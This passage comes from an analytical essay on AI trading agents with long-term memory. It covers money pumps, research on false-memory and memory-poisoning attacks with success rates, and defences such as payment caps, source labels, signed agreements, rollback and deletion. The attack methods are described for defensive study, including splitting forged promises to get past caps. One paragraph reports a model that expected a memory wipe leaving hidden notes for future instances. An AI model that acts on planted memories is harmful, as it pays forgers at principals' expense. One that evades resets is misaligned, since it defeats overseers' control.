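| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 45% |

The prompt injections were worded more persuasively than the false memories. They addressed the model by name and posed as an important message from the user, while a neutral phrase introduced the false memories. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly all the prompt injections but acted on more than half of the false memories. The researchers think that models have become more likely to reject commands in outside text, but accept what looks like their own history.

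The researchers placed the false entries in the model's context themselves, so these rates measure how often an agent acts on a false entry but not how easily an outsider could plant one. All four models are also much weaker than today's strongest. The stronger of the four resisted both kinds of attack better, so current models may be more resistant still.

### What stopped them

The warning about risky memories reduced the share of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 75 to 51 percent. The model completed 126 of its 135 ordinary tasks both with and without the warning.

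Requiring confirmation cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 95 to 48 percent, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 122 to 25. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, since an agent that stops to ask a question has not finished its task. The attacks that still worked are more worrying. D'Oleire Uquillas writes in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an account of the research for Princeton University, that the agent would ask for permission but keep the attacker's address as the default.

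The researchers added three prompt injection detectors to GPT-4o, but they helped little. The best one missed about half of the false memories. The detectors look for commands, but a false memory reads like a record of something the agent has already accepted.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain tasks with false memories attached and 3,000 ordinary tasks. Successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 to 2, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks. But these tasks all had a single step, and the attacks resembled the ones in the training data. The tests also don't seem to include tasks in which the agent had to follow a true entry. A model that ignored its memory altogether would score just as well, but it couldn't use its memory to keep promises.

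### Why an agent that keeps its word is the better target

Suppose the agent's memory store contains a forged promise to pay Cedar $200. An agent that judges every payment by what it will get in return has a reason to refuse, because paying Cedar brings it nothing now. An agent that reliably keeps its promises doesn't apply that test, which would have caught the forgery, so it pays him. It needs to keep promises to make deals like the airline's, which depend on a later refund.

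The firm can't solve this by making its agent a little less reliable. The airline's passenger buys a ticket only if she thinks the chance of a refund is at least two in three. If the agent pays exactly two thirds of the promises in its memory, a forged $200 promise is worth $133 on average to the forger. If it pays 99 percent, customers will trust it more, but the forgery is worth $198 on average.

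Attackers have less reason to forge the list of options that the agent has given up, because that list can only make the agent refuse trades. A false entry might make the principal miss a bargain, which could please a competing buyer, but it doesn't send money to anyone. The agent needs this list to stop a money pump, but it doesn't need a record of promises. A firm willing to give up refunds, pre-orders and other deals that take more than one session could therefore ignore every promise in its memory store and still protect itself from the dean.

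### Pump losses against forgery losses

Suppose a money pump costs an agent without memory $120 a month, and a memory store would stop it. But once a month someone plants a false promise of $200 in the store, and the agent honours it with a probability of 0.8, which is close to the rate for GPT-4o mini. The false promise then costs $160 a month on average, so the memory store leaves the principal $40 a month worse off.

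If no single record can release more than $50, the same forgery costs $40 on average, and the principal is $80 a month better off than without memory.

| What the agent does | Loss to the pump | Average loss to forgery | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no memory | $120 | $0 | $120 |
| Honours any promise in memory | $0 | $160 | $160 |
| Pays at most $50 per record | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Pays at most $50 per record, and the forger plants four | $0 | $160 | $160 |
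| Pays at most $50 a month on the strength of memory | $0 | Up to $50 | Up to $50 |

The result depends heavily on the agent honouring 80 percent of forgeries. If it honoured only 60 percent, the average loss would be $120 and the memory store would make no difference. The result also depends on how often forgeries get through. At 80 percent, an agent without a cap breaks even at three forgeries every four months, and an agent with the $50 cap breaks even at three a month.

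A forger can get around a cap on each record by splitting a false claim across several records. Four records of $50 bring the loss back to $160, so the limit has to cover the total the agent pays out based on its memory, across all its sessions.

The cap also interferes with honest promises. It would hold up the $60 that Claudius might have owed the engineer on his onions, and a forger could use up the whole month's allowance before an honest customer asked for a refund. Claims over the limit should therefore go to the principal instead of failing, so that the cap only limits how much the agent can lose before a person reviews the claims.

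### How false entries get in

How often a forger succeeds depends partly on how the agent decides what to remember. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes into an agent's long-term memory:

- Text from outside tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- The agent has standing instructions to save anything important, and it judges a false statement to be important.
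- The agent summarises a long conversation to save space, and the summary includes the false statement.
- The agent writes up a finished task as a procedure for next time, including a step that an outsider slipped in.

An agent instructed to save anything important can end up with false promises in its memory without any fraud. If a supplier confuses two customers and emails the agent about a fee that was supposedly agreed, the agent may save the agreement as a fact.

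Dash and colleagues trace these problems to nine weaknesses. For example, models can't reliably tell instructions from data, and they lose track of where statements came from. Rules about what to save tend to be vague. Once the model decides to save an entry, most systems store it without checking it.

They then tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases in which an outsider tried to plant something in a document, message or web page. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model.

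| Outcome | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The false entry got into memory | 34% | 67% |
| Once there, it changed a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both happened | About 5% | About 43% |

HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when it decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to exploit. Two agents are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the explanation fits the results.

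This is a problem for an agent that has to keep commitments. A plan to refuse the dean's offers protects the professor only if every later session reads it. Loading memory automatically is the surest way to achieve that, but it also makes every later session read the forged record.

The attack most like a forged promise was a made-up record of a past task. It got into OpenClaw's memory in 32 percent of cases and HERMES's in 73 percent. Prompt injection detectors were again of limited use. The best one caught 84 percent of the attacks with telltale wording, but only 43 percent of those that read like ordinary information. Retraining it on examples of false memories didn't help.

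The principal may not notice the effect of a false record. In one benchmark case from *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a false note from one session changed the payee on later orders, and the benchmark still counted the agent's task as done.

### Checking entries, and what it costs

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. They used five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which are newer than the models in the ElizaOS study. Although the attacker could only send messages, about 98 percent of the false entries got into memory, and the agents acted on about 60 percent.

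One memory system, ExpeL, did better than the others, with rates between 28 and 63 percent depending on the model. It stores past attempts as examples to learn from, and Torres and colleagues think the agent therefore treats them as less authoritative than facts. This supports the idea that an agent is safer when its memories don't bind it. However, ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections 92 percent of the time.

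Their defence checks each memory entry twice. Before the agent saves an entry, a language model scores it on factors such as its source and whether it could cause harm, and a short program uses the scores to decide whether to save it. In the strictest version, a second model looks for signs that the first was fooled. When the agent retrieves an entry, another check compares it with the current request and drops the entry if it looks suspicious.

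With the strictest rules and both checks, fewer than 12 percent of attacks succeeded on average, or 20 percent with the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. At a 12 percent success rate, the forged $200 promise would cost an average of $24 a month instead of $160.

The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. The researchers gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations, then asked questions and set tasks. For the memory system they report in most detail, the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL lost more usefulness as the rules got stricter, and Llama tended to block honest entries along with false ones. The attackers knew nothing about the defence, so they didn't try to get round it.

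But this protection would probably have a bigger downside for an agent that has to honour agreements. The checks rate an entry lower if it comes from outside the firm or contains an instruction, and a genuine agreement with a supplier often does both. The simulated week was mostly about meetings, deadlines and contact details, so it wouldn't show whether the agent had stopped keeping its promises.

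Checking the content of entries can also fail completely. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added plain false statements to a benchmark of long-term memory. These made up 1.2 percent of the entries, but accuracy fell from 85 to 30 percent. A screen for suspicious content rejected none of the 360 false entries, presumably because a plain false statement doesn't look like an attack.

### Recording where each entry came from

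If the content of an entry doesn't show whether it is false, its source might help. The agent could record whether each statement came from the principal, a supplier or a stranger, and use that to decide how much to rely on it.

The evidence for defenses based on an entry's source is mixed. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a check on where entries came from cut the success rate of attacks on small agents from about 80 percent to zero, even with 15 false entries in memory. But those entries were worded as instructions, which made them easier to detect. *Utility Under Attack* tested a search ranking penalty on every entry from an untrusted source. The penalty was so heavy that honest entries from those sources never surfaced either, and accuracy on 120 questions fell to about 4 percent.

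An agent can't do business with outsiders if it can't see what they have told it. So it seems better to let the agent read everything and use the source of each entry to decide what that entry can authorise. For instance, a supplier's statement about his delivery times could inform a purchase, but his statement that the agent owes him money could not trigger a payment.

The label also has to stay with the information when it is summarised or repeated. An agent may summarise a supplier's claim in its own words, making it look like the agent's own conclusion. A trusted tool may repeat the claim, or several false entries may seem to confirm one another. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded up to 68 percent of the time against existing defences. The paper proposes a scheme in which a summary or copy can't have more authority than its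 source. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded and the agents remained as useful as before. The scheme's inventors ran these tests themselves. The scheme also can't help when a trusted source is mistaken.

### Separating what was said from what was agreed

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes the underlying error as giving a stored record the authority of an authenticated source. In its example, a help desk agent reads a claim that a user called Bob is an administrator and saves it as a fact, so a later session trusts Bob's requests more. It would have been correct to save a record that somebody made the claim.

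A purchasing agent could avoid this error by keeping two separate records. One holds notes of what people have said, with their names. The other holds agreements, and only a program that runs when the agent formally accepts an offer can add to it, so summaries and saved emails never go there. The agent never makes a payment because of something in the notes. If Cedar writes that the agent owes him $200, the agent notes his claim, finds no agreement and doesn't pay.

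Checking claims against the record of agreements only works if the agent makes all its promises through the formal step. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt about refunds in an ordinary chat, and the tribunal still held the airline responsible. A similar agent that checked only its record of agreements would reject a valid claim like his. Before refusing a claim that doesn't match an agreement, the agent should therefore search the transcripts of its own messages or pass the claim to the principal.

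The record of agreements would be harder to forge if both sides signed it. Cedar's signature alone proves only that he claims the money. If the agent's side also signs each agreement with a key that the model can't read, an outsider who writes to the memory store can't produce a valid entry. The signatures also help in disputes, since neither side can later deny the terms.

The ElizaOS agents show the limit of signatures, because their keys were safe and the agents still made the wrong payments. A forger without the agent's key can still try to get the agent to sign. The signing program should therefore apply its own limits, such as refusing any promise above $50 that the principal hasn't approved. Each agreement also needs a number and should be marked as paid once the agent has paid it, or Cedar could present the same valid promise every month. Signatures also don't prevent bad deals, since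 the agent that sold $50 credits for $1 might well have signed for them.

### Confirmation before payment

The principal could instead approve payments personally, through a separate channel such as a phone notification. Patlan and colleagues call this a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. They also suggest a fixed list of approved recipients, which would have stopped the redirected payments in their tests unless the attacker could change the list. But the list would repeatedly block an agent that deals with new suppliers, and it wouldn't stop a forged promise from someone already on it.

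If each approval takes two minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, approving all hundred payments a month costs $200, which is more than the forged promise costs on average. If the principal approves only payments over $50 that rest on a past promise, and there are five of those a month, approval costs $10.

The approval request also has to contain something that the forger couldn't have written. If it takes the recipient and amount from the agent's memory, the principal has no independent record to check them against. The approval request should show the original request or signed agreement next to the pending payment, so that a different address stands out.

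## What is lost when an agent can no longer be reset

A forged promise costs a principal money only if the agent carries it from one session into the next. An agent with no memory store returns to the same starting state whenever a session ends, so if a web page misleads it on Monday, it starts Tuesday's session unaffected. The reset also means that the agent the firm runs is the one it tested before launch, apart from whatever the agent reads in the current session. However, a dealer can start the same money pump again in every new session.

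### A false memory that waits

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document that a user gives to an AI assistant, such as a web page or an email. The document leads the assistant to save a made-up fact about the user. This false memory takes effect in a later conversation on a related subject, when the document is gone and the attacker has no access. In one example, a marketing page makes the assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which affects what the assistant later buys.

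A false preference could be worse for a trading agent than a false debt. Suppose the principal prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so nobody can money-pump her agent. If a dealer plants a memory that she now prefers C to A, the agent's preferences become cyclic, like the professor's. A list of the options it has given up would limit the loss to $40. An agent that is reset daily takes its preferences from its instructions every morning, so a supplier's web page can't change them for longer than a day.

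The researchers tested the saving, fetching and use of false memories separately. First, they gave assistants 700 combinations of a document and a false memory and counted how often the assistant saved the memory. In 200 combinations, the memory concerned actions, such as how to use a tool, and in the rest it concerned conversation, beliefs or preferences. They then put 400 false memories into stores alongside genuine ones, opened new conversations, and counted how often the memory system fetched the false memory and how often the assistant acted on it. The table gives the results for memories about actions when the later task was on a related subject.

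| Model | Saved, if the model manages its own memory | Saved, if a separate program does | Fetched later | Acted on once fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 59% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 65% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

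The models differed most in what they saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to save a memory about actions, though it saved 64 percent of the other kind when it managed its own memory. Once a false memory was stored, even Claude usually acted on it. Some of the difference comes from the software around the model, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it used other developers' memory set-ups.

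When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the three stages, the attack worked between 3 and 66 percent of the time for memories about actions, depending on the model. It worked at most 5 percent of the time when the later task was unrelated to the false memory. They also tried some of their attacks by hand on the companies' public chat sites, where 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. This confirms that the attack works outside the laboratory, but these rates are high partly because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

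These newer models don't seem any more sceptical of their own records than the ones Patlan and colleagues tested, though the two tests are too different to compare closely.

Instructing models not to save memories from outside text worked well on some models and badly on others. A carefully refined set of instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about conversation and preferences from 95 to 6 percent, but the rate rose to 65 percent when the researchers adapted the attack to the new instructions.

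### One false entry becomes several

A false entry can also multiply. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one false instruction into something an agent read in its first session, then followed the agent through later sessions, up to 60 in the longest runs. The attacker did nothing more. The agent did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, starting each session with a fresh context and whatever its memory system returned. The researchers compared five memory systems, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

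The table shows results for runs within a single type of work that used false instructions the researchers tuned to each memory system. A harmful action is one that carries out the false instruction.

| Memory system | Harmful action in the first session | Harmful action in at least one later session | Share of later tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |
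| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |

A firm that reset the agent after every session would face only the risk in the first column. With Graphiti, someone who watched the first session would usually see nothing wrong, but the agent later took a harmful action in three runs out of ten.

The false instruction spreads when the agent fetches it, acts on it and records what it did, because the record becomes a second entry that supports the first. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make a false instruction look like an established requirement. When a later session retrieved false material, that material included a copy between 37 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the memory system.

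The harm adds up, but the risk per task usually doesn't grow. In longer runs that mixed all four types of work, later tasks were less likely to go wrong in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which always keeps a core section of its memory in the model's context. About 15 percent of its tasks still went wrong more than 30 sessions later.

The attack also weakened when the agent already had a long history. After about 48 ordinary conversations, the agent took a harmful action in 0 to 5 percent of later tasks. A small rate per task can still matter. With Memora the rate was 5 percent, but 45 percent of runs had at least one harmful action. Runs averaged about 21 later sessions, so this is roughly one harmful action per run, or two to three in each run that had any.

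### Following a memory that doesn't fit the task

An entry can also mislead an agent without being forged, for example when a supplier has changed its terms. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested how web-browsing agents respond to memories that conflict with their task. They gave each agent a short passage of advice that was helpful, plausible but wrong for the task, or about a different task, and compared its actions with those in a run without memory.

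On tasks where the agent had no firm approach of its own, it adopted conflicting advice 86 percent of the time and helpful advice 55 percent of the time, averaged over four models. Where it already had a firm approach, the rates were 43 and 35 percent. Helpful advice often recommends what the agent would have done anyway, while conflicting advice always recommends something new, so the higher rates for conflicting advice don't mean that agents trust bad advice more.

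Agents that went wrong seldom recovered. When the conflicting advice stayed in view throughout, the two Qwen3.5 models returned to the path they would have taken without memory in 13 percent of cases, and the two Gemma 4 models did so in about 31 percent. In a second set of 231 longer tasks, agents returned to that path between 45 and 61 percent of the time, but they completed 1.3 percent of the tasks, compared with between 11 and 23 percent without memory. They had often submitted the wrong form before they returned, and a purchasing agent that has already sent a payment to the wrong place has the same problem.

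Conflicting advice also lowered the success rates of better models more. All five models followed the first step of the advice on 63 to 72 percent of tasks. On the tasks where they did, the largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 49 to 24 percent, while the smallest Gemma model's fell from 23 to 21 percent.

Chen and colleagues added a warning to verify the memory before acting. On the larger Qwen model, this recovered 17 of the 21 percentage points lost to conflicting memories, but it also lost 11 of the 31 points gained from helpful ones. On these figures, the warning helps overall only if more than about 39 percent of the memories an agent reads are wrong. Even an agent with many forged records would probably read a smaller share of wrong memories than that.

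The agent did better when it tried each task without memory first and saw the memory only if it failed. With helpful memories, this worked slightly better than always showing them. But the method works only if someone can detect the failure and the agent can start the task again. A purchasing agent can't take back its first payment, and a session that ignores an old promise may look successful until the customer complains.

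### Restoring last week's memory

The simplest remedy for a false entry is to roll the memory store back to an earlier copy. Suppose the firm saves a copy every Sunday. On Monday, someone plants a false promise to pay Cedar $200. During the week, the agent also makes twenty genuine commitments, such as refunds, pre-orders and delivery dates. On Saturday, the firm discovers the forgery and restores Sunday's copy, which removes the false promise and all twenty genuine commitments.

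If the agent would have honoured the forgery 80 percent of the time, rolling back saves $160 on average. But it loses money overall if each forgotten commitment costs more than $8 to put right, as it would if each customer were owed a $10 credit. Rolling back would save more if the false entry redirected every payment to a regular supplier, since the losses would otherwise continue each week.

Rolling back also changes only the memory. Suppose that during the same week the agent traded A for C and then C for B with the dean, paying $20 each time. It still holds B, but the restored memory has no record that it ever gave up A. When the dean offers A for another $20, the agent accepts and completes the cycle, which the lost record would have prevented. Customers will also remember their dealings with the agent, and some will have screenshots, as Jake Moffatt did.

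The firm also has to know when the false entry arrived. If it restores too recent a copy, it loses the genuine commitments made since that copy and still has the false entry. A sleeper memory may do nothing for weeks, and if the firm finds it after six weeks, the firm has to give up about 120 commitments to remove it.

The firm can avoid most of this loss if it already keeps a separate record of agreements and trades. It can restore the old copy and then add the record's entries since Sunday. This brings back the twenty commitments and the two trades but not the forged promise. The agent loses only its informal notes from the week, such as which supplier was slow to answer.

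### Deleting only the false entry

The alternative is to delete only the false entry. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) calls this active forgetting, in contrast to passive forgetting, where entries fade by themselves. One system it describes, MemoryBank, follows the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's finding that memories decay unless reinforced.

Passive forgetting works badly for an agent with commitments. If reading an entry counts as reinforcing it, a false entry about a regular supplier will stay in memory because the agent reads it with every order. The record of a genuine contract to buy onions in January may go unread for two months and disappear just before the agent needs it.

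To delete the right entries, the firm needs good records. *FSFM* (2026), a design for selective forgetting, calls for a standard format so that a program can identify entries, rules for when and how to delete them, and a connection to the system that retrieves memories. A trading agent should also record:

- which session wrote each entry, and which document, message or person it came from
- which later entries drew on it
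- which sessions read it, and what they paid or promised afterwards.

Deleting an entry from an agent's memory may not remove its effects, because later entries can repeat what it said. Suppose Monday's entry says that the firm owes Cedar $50 a week. On Wednesday, the agent pays Cedar and notes a payment "under the standing agreement". On Friday, it writes a summary of the week that lists Cedar as a supplier with a contract. If the firm deletes only Monday's entry, the other two will still lead the next session to pay. The firm also has to delete Wednesday's note and remove the contract from Friday's summary while keeping the rest. If the entries are linked in a network, it has to repair the links too. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) proposes a system that removes obsolete entries from such a network while preserving the relationships among the rest.

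*MemoryDojo* traced copies of a false instruction by comparing the store before and after the first session, and by having a language model compare each entry that came back later with the original. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the instruction themselves. A firm could make the same comparisons if it saved the store after every session, but it would first have to find the session in which things went wrong.

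The firm also has to decide who may delete memory entries. *Deep Research* describes Memory-R1, a system that trains a model to choose when to delete an entry. This might work for notes on office supplies, but an outsider who can persuade such a model to delete entries could get the record of a debt erased, or get contract A removed from the list of options the agent has given up. It would be safer to let only the principal cancel agreements, and to mark them void instead of erasing them so that the firm still has evidence in a dispute.

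Deletion is harder still if the agent stores its memory in the model's parameters, as RPMem does, because there is no separate entry to remove. Machine unlearning studies how to remove specific information from a trained model, but a firm in a hurry would probably reload the old parameters, which is another rollback.

### Deals that require forgetting

An agent that can be relied on to forget can also make deals that other agents can't. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that designers often have good reasons to make AI agents forget, and that such forgetting is easier to model than human forgetting because it follows predictable rules.

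*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives several examples of deals that depend on an agent's ability to forget. One addresses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described, in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it but has no reason to pay once he has seen it. Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a $500 report on suppliers' prices. If it can prove that it will forget the report unless it buys, the seller can safely show it the whole report. A human buyer can't credibly promise to forget, and neither can an agent that keeps everything it reads.

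Forgetting its customers can also help a seller set prices. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to the computer engineer Wei Dai, a customer visits a shop on two days and wants one item each day. He values the item at the same amount on both days, and the shop considers every amount between $0 and $10 equally likely. If the shop remembers him, it charges $3 on the first day, then $6 on the second day if he bought and $3 if he didn't. A customer who values the item at $5 therefore waits, because buying on the first day would only raise the second day's price.

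A shop that remembers its customers earns an average of $4.50 from each. If it can't remember them, it charges $5 on both days and earns $5. Memory costs the shop 50 cents per customer because customers anticipate how the shop would use it.

Under the same assumptions, however, the customer gains $3.25 on average from a shop that remembers him and only $2.50 from one that doesn't. An agent shopping for him would prefer the shop that remembers, so the shop can't expect its customers to help it forget.

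In another example, a buyer at a bazaar offers $4,000 for a rug priced at $10,000. Normally, each side holds out to convince the other that it will never give way. But if the vendor can see that the buyer keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling, he gains nothing by holding out, so he accepts $4,000. Forgetting may protect shopkeeping agents in the same way, since a *Journal* reporter needed more than 140 messages to wear Claudius down. Customers would then repeat the same request until the agent agreed. If an agent with no memory of earlier requests grants one in ten, a customer who asks ten times will succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time.

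### Proving that an agent has forgotten

All of these deals require proof, because an agent that says it has deleted something could have kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The hardware can prove cryptographically to the other party which program is running inside. That program can read the report, decide whether to buy it, and delete it if it declines. One study they cite found that running language models this way slowed the hardware by at most 7 percent.

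The seal is imperfect, and researchers have extracted secrets from such processors by watching their timing and patterns of memory use. The proof also covers only what stays inside. If the agent can send a message or write a file before its memory disappears, the information can get out that way.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how, during safety testing, an Anthropic model that expected a memory wipe tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. A reset therefore has to cover every place where the agent can write, including shared files, calendars and emails to itself. Hadfield and Koh think economists should study agents that can influence their own memories, but warn that such situations are hard to analyse.

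An agent can forget a seller's secrets and still protect itself from money pumps, as long as the confidentiality agreement lets it keep a record of its past holdings and fees. An agreement that required it to forget the trades themselves would remove this protection and help anyone trying to exploit the agent.

### Privacy, storage and testing

Persistent memory also lets an attacker steal more. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that tricks an agent into forwarding invoices to a stranger. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the instruction as its user's preference and forward every invoice from then on. Even accurate records can hurt the people they describe. In the shop example, the record of the first purchase lets the shop double the price.

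Keeping the data takes little storage. If an agent runs 100 sessions a day and each fills a window of 128,000 tokens, a year's transcripts take up roughly 18 gigabytes, which is less than many phones hold. Reading them back takes more resources. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, a report on agents that play a card game, notes that a log that grows with every turn makes a model slower, more expensive and less accurate.

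Testing is affected most, because an agent's behaviour now depends on a memory store that changes every day. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether memories make models too agreeable. One model judged facts correctly 49 percent of the time without memory, and 31 percent when it had the full record of earlier conversations.

Test results from one memory store may not hold for another. In the mixed runs of *MemoryDojo*, false instructions still affected about 15 percent of tasks with Letta when the agent started with an empty store, but none when it started with 48 old conversations. A firm that tested five memory systems with empty stores might reject Letta, although it was the safest of the five once the store had filled up. The firm also cannot test every possible store, because even twenty entries that may each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations.

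A firm can still test copies of the memory stores its agents use. The card game researchers published frozen snapshots of their agents' memory, along with 298 complete games, so that others can test different designs from the same starting point. They also divided the memory into named layers, which makes it easier to see which part causes a given behaviour. They have not yet compared this design with a growing log under the same conditions, and they tested only one of the game's characters.

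A purchasing firm could do something similar every week. It would copy the live memory store, give the copy to a test agent with no access to money, and offer that agent the dean's trades a few hundred times. If 300 trials cost $15, the firm with 200 branches would pay $15 a week to test one shared store, or $3,000 a week to test 200 separate ones. The tests would still miss any entry that the live agent saved after the copy was made.

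## Price lists, limits and signed mandates that need no memory

A firm wouldn't have to test memory stores every week if its agent traded by a memoryless rule, one that depends only on what the agent holds and what someone offers it now. Wentworth's rule of trading only for something strictly better is memoryless, but it doesn't protect the professor. A memoryless rule is safe from every circle of trades exactly when someone could write a price list that fits the agent's behaviour.

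### The price-list test

Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the most the agent will pay to swap option *x* for option *y*. It is negative if the agent must be paid to swap. A dealer who leads the agent through a loop of swaps can collect at most the sum of these amounts, so the dealer can profit only if some loop has a positive sum.

No loop can take money from the agent exactly when it is possible to give every option a price *p* such that, for every swap,

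*w*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *p*(*y*) − *p*(*x*).

In other words, the agent never pays more for a swap than the swap adds to the price of what it holds.

Such a list makes the agent safe because the payment limits around a loop sum to zero. If the agent swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, it pays at most *p*(C) − *p*(A), then *p*(B) − *p*(C), then *p*(A) − *p*(B). Each price is added once and subtracted once, so the agent pays at most zero in total. The same is true of a loop of any length.

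Suppose the prices are $10 for A, $9 for B and $8 for C. The agent will pay up to $1 to swap C for B and up to $1 to swap B for A, but it must be paid at least $2 to swap A for C, so a dealer who takes it through all three swaps makes no profit. No price list would let the agent pay $1 for each of the three swaps. C would have to cost at least $1 more than A, B at least $1 more than C, and A at least $1 more than B, which would make A cost at least $3 more than itself. An agent that did pay $1 for each swap would lose $3 to the dealer every time it went through all three.

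The other half of the proof builds a price list for an agent that no loop can exploit. Let the price of an option be the most a dealer could collect by leading the agent along any route of swaps that ends there, wherever the route starts. Standing still counts as a route that collects nothing, so no price is below zero. The prices are also finite. A route that visits an option twice contains a loop, and removing the loop never lowers the total because the dealer gains nothing from any loop. The dealer therefore only has to consider routes without repeats, and a finite set of options has finitely many of those.

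The best route to *x* collects *p*(*x*). Adding a swap from *x* to *y* gives a route to *y* that collects *p*(*x*) + *w*(*x*, *y*). The best route to *y* collects at least that much, so *p*(*y*) ≥ *p*(*x*) + *w*(*x*, *y*), which is the condition above rearranged.

The online post *Money pumping* proves a related result about preferences that doesn't involve amounts of money. It considers pumps that return both sides to exactly where they started, so the dealer can repeat them. An agent whose preferences are complete, continuous and unaffected by the wording of the question is immune to these pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. The price-list test doesn't require complete preferences, because an agent that refuses a swap at every price has a very low *w* for it.

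### What the agent gives up

An agent without memory can be safe from every loop only if it trades as if it followed one consistent ranking. It never accepts a swap that would be a loss on its price list, although it may turn down swaps that would not be losses.

An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album can pass or fail the test. If it will swap the egg for the album for nothing and pay up to $20 to swap back, the most it will pay around the loop totals $20, and no price list fits. If it requires $50 to swap in either direction, the total is minus $100, and any list that prices the two within $50 of each other fits.

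This second agent is safe, but it misses free gains, like an agent following Wentworth's rule. If the dealer offered $30 with each swap, the second agent would refuse both swaps, while an agent that prices the two items equally would end up with the egg and $60. To trade freely within the gap, the second agent would need a list of the options it has turned down. An agent with cyclic preferences also has to give something up. The professor could keep preferring A to B and B to C, but she would have to refuse to swap A for C or remember enough to stop the cycle later.

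The agent has to price its holdings as a whole, not just the item it is trading. Suppose it prices a printer at $100, toner at $20 and the two together at $150, because neither is much use alone. A dealer can sell it the pair for $150, buy back the printer for $100 and the toner for $20, and keep $30. Selling the printer lowers the price of the agent's holdings from $150 to $20, so it should have asked for $130.

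Trades that involve chance can also cause a loss that the test misses. Suppose the agent prices two pens at $5 each but will pay $6 for a sealed box that contains one of them. The dealer sells it the box for $6, waits for the agent to open it, and then pays $5 for whichever pen was inside. *Money pumping* calls this a weak money pump, because the dealer needs a new sealed box to repeat the trick. To escape these pumps too, an agent with transitive preferences has to satisfy the independence axiom. Roughly, if it likes one option at least as much as another, it must still do so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

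The simplest way to satisfy this axiom is to price every gamble at its average payoff. Lichtenstein's student would then have priced his long shot slightly below the safe bet he chose.

### A market maker that never remembers a customer

Automated market makers have used memoryless rules with real money for years. These programs hold a pool of two or more cryptocurrency tokens and swap them with anyone. The best-known design follows the constant-product rule, which requires the product of the two token quantities to stay the same after every swap.

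Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000 and must keep their product at 1,000,000. A trader who pays in $250 raises the dollars to $1,250, so the pool must hold 800 tokens and he gets 200. If he returns the 200 tokens, the pool is back at 1,000 tokens and must hold $1,000, so he gets his $250 back. Splitting the purchase into fifty small ones or trading under fifty names would make no difference, because the pool always holds $1,000 when it holds 1,000 tokens.

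This rule amounts to a price list for the pool's stock of tokens. The price of the stock is $5,000 minus 1,000,000 divided by the number of tokens. (The $5,000 is arbitrary, since only differences matter.)

| Tokens in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Price of the token stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | $800 | $4,200 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 800 | $1,250 | $3,750 |

The last two columns always add up to $5,000, so no trade changes the total. Most pools also charge a fee on each swap, so a round trip costs the trader a little.

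### How rounding broke Balancer's pools

On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange that runs on pools like these. Balancer had designed the pools they attacked for tokens that should trade close to a known rate. The quantity these pools kept steady was *D*, which represents the total value in the pool, rather than the product used in the constant-product rule. Each pool issued shares, priced at *D* divided by the number of shares.

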